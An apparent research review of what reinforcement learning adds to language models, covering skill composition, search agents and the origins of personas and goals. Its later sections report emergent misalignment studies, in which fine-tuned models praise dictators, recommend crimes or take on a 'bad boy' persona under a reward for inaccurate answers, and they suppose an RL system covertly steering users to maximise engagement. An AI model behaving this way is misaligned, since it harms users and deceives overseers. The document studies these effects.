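| Yes | Yes | Amplification: RL mainly raises pass@1 | Ordinary RL |
| Rarely or never | Yes | Composition limit: RL works only if it meets some successes | Composed examples, easier problems first or partial solutions |
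| Rarely or never | No | Acquisition limit: RL has little to build on | Train the missing steps |
| Yes | No | A faulty test, a memorised answer or an unexpected method | Read the successful solutions |

To help find where a model fails to combine skills, researchers also give it the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes correctly. If its success rate jumps from 2% with no steps given to 70% with two, it can probably carry out the rest but has trouble getting started. Some increase is inevitable, though, because fewer steps remain.

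Qu tried the protocol in the digit-string experiment, where one operation moves the first digit to the end and the other adds three to the first digit. Each model had one of six training histories before RL. The table shows accuracy on problems that mix the operations, before and after RL:

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
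| One operation, 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Sampling complete solutions before RL predicted well which models would improve. All nine models with any success improved, while the only one to improve among the nine without any was the Gemma model with the six solved training problems. If it solved each of them once in 64 attempts, its success rate over all 2,000 training problems was about 1 in 21,000, far lower than in the five-step example above.

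Testing the steps alone was less reliable. It would place the three models trained on one operation and 300 mixed examples at the acquisition limit, because they could use the other operation only within complete solutions, yet RL improved all three. Qu acknowledges that this measurement may not add predictive power. It does help explain what the models needed, because 100 mixed examples were enough for those that knew both operations but did not help those that knew only one.

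The evidence also comes only from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on a task with two operations and steps that are known in advance. A geometry problem can have several valid proofs with different steps, so a model might fail a test of the steps in one proof but be able to follow those in another.

### Balanced solutions come first

Some combinations are harder to learn than others of the same length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this in Countdown, where every solution is a tree of operations. Three ways to make 24 from four numbers show the main shapes:

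- *Balanced*: (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) joins two parts of equal size.
- *Left-heavy*: (1 + 3) × 7 − 4 does most of the work before the final operation.
- *Right-heavy*: 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) begins with the 6 and the division sign, and most of the work follows.

The researchers ran RL on Qwen2.5 models without fine-tuning them on examples first, using puzzles with three or four numbers. They made every form of solution about equally common, because ordinary Countdown data consists largely of easy additions. The models learned balanced solutions first and right-heavy ones last. The table shows how often an answer of each shape was correct after RL, for four-number puzzles:

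| Final operation and model | Left-heavy | Balanced | Right-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, 1.5 billion parameters | 81% | 92% | 73% |
| Subtraction, 7 billion | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| Division, 1.5 billion | 77% | 88% | 61% |
| Division, 7 billion | 83% | 91% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of right-heavy solutions to planning, because a model has to write "6 ÷" before it writes the bracket that makes this a good start. Models trained with SFT learned the solution shapes in a different order, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzles alone. However, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions shrank or disappeared in the largest model, and it may matter little in much larger ones.

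The models also formed combinations they had not practised. The researchers removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C or extended that form to four numbers. After RL on the remaining puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the three-number form and then the longer ones. It could write such expressions before RL, but hardly ever did for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. This is better evidence that RL can build on skills from earlier training than the string experiments provide, because nobody had fine-tuned the model on Countdown. Like the grid-world agents, which reached familiar subgoals in new orders, the model already had the component skills and had to learn when to use them.

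There is weak evidence of the same preference in formal proofs. The researchers compared proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, an RL-trained model, with the proofs in its fine-tuning data. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of the fine-tuning data but 29% of the model's proofs, while balanced proofs rose from 51% to 56%. The developers had not released the pre-RL model, so part of the change may have come from fine-tuning.

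### Skills that improve alone and fail together

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether skills combine in harder mathematics. They built a benchmark from 40 programs that generate problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and number theory. For each pair of skills, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems that each needed one of the two, then tested it on problems that needed both.

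The model improved at most of the separate skills. For example, its accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But on the combined problems it usually improved by only a few points or not at all. Accuracy on the two best combinations rose by 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one of their skills with a similar one reduced the gain substantially.

This agrees with the string experiment, in which RL on single functions barely improved performance on nested ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training gave the model no incentive to combine skills, because no practice problem required it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills was not always enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the separate skills.

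In some cases, the two skills are also not enough to solve the combined test. In one pair, the model learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. The combined test asks for the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that looks only for shared real roots will miss it. The model needs another idea, such as applying Euclid's method for whole numbers to polynomials. It could therefore fail because it can't combine the two skills or because it lacks a third.

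RL helped even less when a familiar method no longer worked and the model had to find a different one. Accuracy on these problems mostly stayed near zero. On one set of matrix problems, RL lowered accuracy by 30 points from about 70%, apparently by strengthening the method that suited the practice problems.

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, whose accuracy fell towards zero on the most complex problems. These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's, so their scores do not show what current models can do. The RL results come only from two 7-billion-parameter models and short training runs. They show that a model can practise two skills separately and still fail to combine them. A larger model, or one that had practised other combinations, might not fail in the same way.

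## Test tool-using agents and the pursuit of goals

Results from mathematics may not carry over to tool-using agents, because RL has more steps to join in an agent's task than in a single answer. A model solving a mathematics problem reads one prompt and writes one answer, whereas an agent acts, sees the result and acts again, so its early choices change what it sees later. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the film before it knows whom to look up next. If it takes the wrong name from the first result, its later searches will be about the wrong person.

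*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* measures this with pass@(*k*,*T*), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt can use a tool at most *T* times. The formula is the same as for ordinary pass@*k*, except that *c* is the number of correct answers among *n* attempts made under the limit *T*. Raising *k* and *T* separately shows whether more attempts and more tool use each help.

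### RL and imitation on the same 200 questions

The study started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, and gave it a search tool. For each question, the tool searched ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence. The researchers trained one copy with RL, rewarding only correct final answers, and fine-tuned another on one worked example per question. Both copies used the same 200 questions. Half of the questions needed two independent searches, and in the other half the second search depended on the result of the first.

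The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt. The models had no tool for the mathematics problems, and neither copy had trained on any problems of that kind.

| Test problems | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Change from start to RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
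| Independent lookups | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Dependent lookups | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

The researchers report no expansion on mathematics, a small one on independent lookups and a substantial one on dependent lookups. But RL's net gain over the starting model was four problems for both kinds of lookup. The dependent lookups stand out because SFT did worse on them than the starting model. RL solved nine of these problems that SFT did not, and SFT solved only one that RL did not. If each of those ten problems were equally likely to favour either method, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. For the 5-to-1 split between RL and the starting model, the figure is 22%, so that gain could easily be chance. SFT also solved five more mathematics problems than the starting model, although its training data contained no mathematics.

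The researchers attribute the difference between RL and SFT to the learning signal, since both methods used the same questions. But the amount of practice also differed. RL used about 16,000 of the model's own attempts, while SFT made three passes over 200 examples written to a fixed template. This may be why SFT made the model's searches more uniform. In 64 attempts at a dependent question, the SFT model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model.

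The RL model did slightly worse than the starting model with a single attempt at the dependent questions (33.5% against 36.3%) and moved ahead only with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. On the five newly solved problems, the starting model had found the right first paragraph but failed to turn it into a useful second search, so what RL added looks like composition. The researchers themselves conclude that RL shifted probability among strategies the model already had. If so, the starting model might have solved some of the five with more attempts, since failing 64 times is compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%.

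The results for different values of *T* also suggest that the test requires less chaining than it appears to. The starting model solved 67% of the dependent questions in 64 attempts with only one search, and 76% with two. With one search, it may have guessed the missing link or found the second paragraph directly among the ten. On independent lookups, the starting model's accuracy with one attempt fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. In theory, pass@(*k*,*T*) should never fall as *T* rises, because an agent can leave the extra searches unused.

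### A search agent that learned what to keep

*KARL* (Databricks, 2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, which was also already post-trained, to run much longer searches of large document collections, with up to 200 steps each. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised it and continued from the summary.

One version learned to write biomedical reports from many sources, and its score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds of RL. On average, the best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the starting model. Another version learned to identify a person or thing from several clues. Of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, this version solved 37.2% at least some of the time, although the researchers had removed those questions from its training data.

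The Databricks researchers interpret both results as evidence that RL taught new capabilities. The first result is stronger evidence because the whole curve moved up. The second lacks Yang's control, which gives the starting model more attempts at the questions it failed. A model that solves a question 4% of the time will fail 16 times in a row about half the time, and then has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in the next 16.

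A further experiment identified one of the skills that improved. The researchers let one model search and another write the summaries, using the clue task:

| Model that searches | Summaries by the starting model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Most of the gain came from better summaries. The starting model could use these summaries without having been trained on them, so summarising was a separable subtask that improved the whole search. But GLM 4.5 Air could have learned to search and summarise during its earlier post-training. For the same reason, neither agent study can show that pretraining supplied the skills RL built on.

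### Skill, acted goals and stable goals

These search agents pursued goals that a user had given them. Whether pretraining also supplies goals is a separate matter, and the answer depends on which of three things a model has:

- *Subtask skill*: the model can carry out a step, such as finding a document or writing a persuasive message.
- *An acted goal*: when the context calls for it, the model writes or acts as a character who wants something.
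- *A stable goal*: the model favours the same outcome across different prompts, roles and tasks, and tries another method when one is blocked.

A model that writes a convincing con artist has the first two. It has the third only if it also tries to deceive people when nobody has asked for a con artist.

Base models can write characters who act on goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. This fits Andreas's argument that language models infer the goals of the people they write about, but the model need not keep David's goal after the story ends.

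Such a character is usually called a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. The speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends, but the values have to stay consistent. According to the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is the selection link applied to character. If this account is right, a small amount of training that suits a different character should change the Assistant's behaviour well beyond the training task.

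### A narrow lesson that changes the whole character

Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who supplies them for a course is not.

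In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the character inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 answers containing bad advice in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. Bad advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice did not.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, found the 1,000 whose activation rose most after the bad training, and steered the model with each. The most effective feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure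 code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%.

The same team also produced the effect with RL. When they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, it became misaligned on other topics too. In its reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably already had a character that fitted the reward, rather than learning a whole one from it. But both GPT-4o and o3-mini had been post-trained, and a feature that responds to villains in pretraining text does not prove that the base model could act on it.

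### Did pretraining supply the character?

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence because it studies checkpoints from pretraining. The researchers asked OLMo-3-7B to continue descriptions of a character called Alex who was, for example, intent on causing harm. They subtracted the average activations for a harmless Alex to get a vector for evil, and made others for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour remained weak. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained model, so post-training had kept directions that pretraining built. However, the tests measured the tone and content of short answers, so they are evidence about traits and acted goals.

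Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning on bad advice depends on such a representation. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in the model's activations to define a small subspace. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

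The subspace clearly matters, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which may be the only reason the model did not become broadly misaligned. Nadaf took the subspace from a post-trained model, so it is also unclear where the subspace came from. In Nadaf's coding runs, the security-course version produced slightly more misaligned answers than the ordinary insecure code, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues had found.

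*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature search in four open models. A single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning. The researchers then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the harmful features. Pages about villains and domination ranked high, but fine-tuning on such pages did not produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material produced it in up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers, compared with 4.0% when the other model worked from random pages.

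Both the villainous content and its form therefore contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers may have attached an existing persona to the assistant role, which a web page about a villain does not do. *Story Imprinting* (2026) is some evidence against that explanation, because it found that assistants took on traits from third-person stories about human characters they resembled. Stories may have this effect when the character is enough like the assistant.

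Changing the pretraining data tests more directly whether such behavior originates in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of written scenarios. The model trained without added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the data, lowered this to 9%, while documents about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%.

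After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved systems. Pretraining had clearly influenced the later assistant. But the model pretrained with text about badly behaved systems also ended up better than the ordinary one, so post-training did not simply preserve the effects of pretraining. Each scenario was a single multiple-choice question, so the results do not show which goals a model would pursue over many steps.

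### One character or several changes?

If bad training selects a single malicious persona, the model should behave like that persona consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad answers and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice identified with the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice never did, but when asked each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

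This is evidence against one uniform persona, but self-description is an imperfect test because a deceptive character would also claim to be well behaved. Weckauff and colleagues found stronger evidence in the activations, where the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment are nearly unrelated. Training could therefore change one without the other.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to simulate characters. They asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers, and a measure of each persona's consistency fell by 75% on average. Training on secure code lowered the same measure by 60%, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.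 The additional drop from insecure code appeared in all four families, without a detectable loss of general knowledge. A model that simulates characters less consistently is less likely to have acquired a stable goal.

### Tests of where goal pursuit comes from

To show that reward selected a goal and did not create it, researchers would need to find the same pursuit in the base model, or something in the base model that RL cannot do without. The work above comes close to several such tests:

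| Test | Result that would favour selection | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Give an untouched base model tools and a suitable prompt | It pursues the goal over many steps and works around obstacles | Both search-agent studies began with post-trained models |
| Transfer a direction from the base model to a trained agent | The agent pursues the same goal in unfamiliar tasks | Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for traits in short answers |
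| Remove the direction during RL | The goal does not develop, but the model still learns the task | Nadaf used SFT, and the model did not learn the task |
| Vary the characters in pretraining, then apply the same RL | The trained agents pursue correspondingly different goals | Tice and colleagues varied the data but tested multiple-choice answers, without RL on agents |
| Compare the base and trained models in several roles | The base model has the same preference when prompted as the character | Marks and colleagues compared them outside the assistant role, without such a prompt |

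The last comparison comes closest to testing for a stable goal. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. They then let the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, including some that swapped the sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model gave each side about 50%.

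Post-training had therefore led the model to show a preference beyond the Assistant's own turns. It may have created this preference, or it may have made a character's existing preference apply more widely. Prompting the base model with a description of a character who dislikes harmful tasks would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the model only completed one sentence, which is far from pursuing an outcome over many steps.

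Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce goal pursuit in networks that have no existing personas to draw on. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL alone. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse personas because doing so is an easier way to satisfy most post-training objectives, but they think much larger RL runs could make new goals more likely.

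They also describe how selecting among personas could itself create a goal. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. RL might build a simple mechanism that switches to whichever persona holds the current user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement because of the reward, even though none of the personas learned in pretraining would want it. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the system's choices across many users, because examining any one persona would not reveal the goal.
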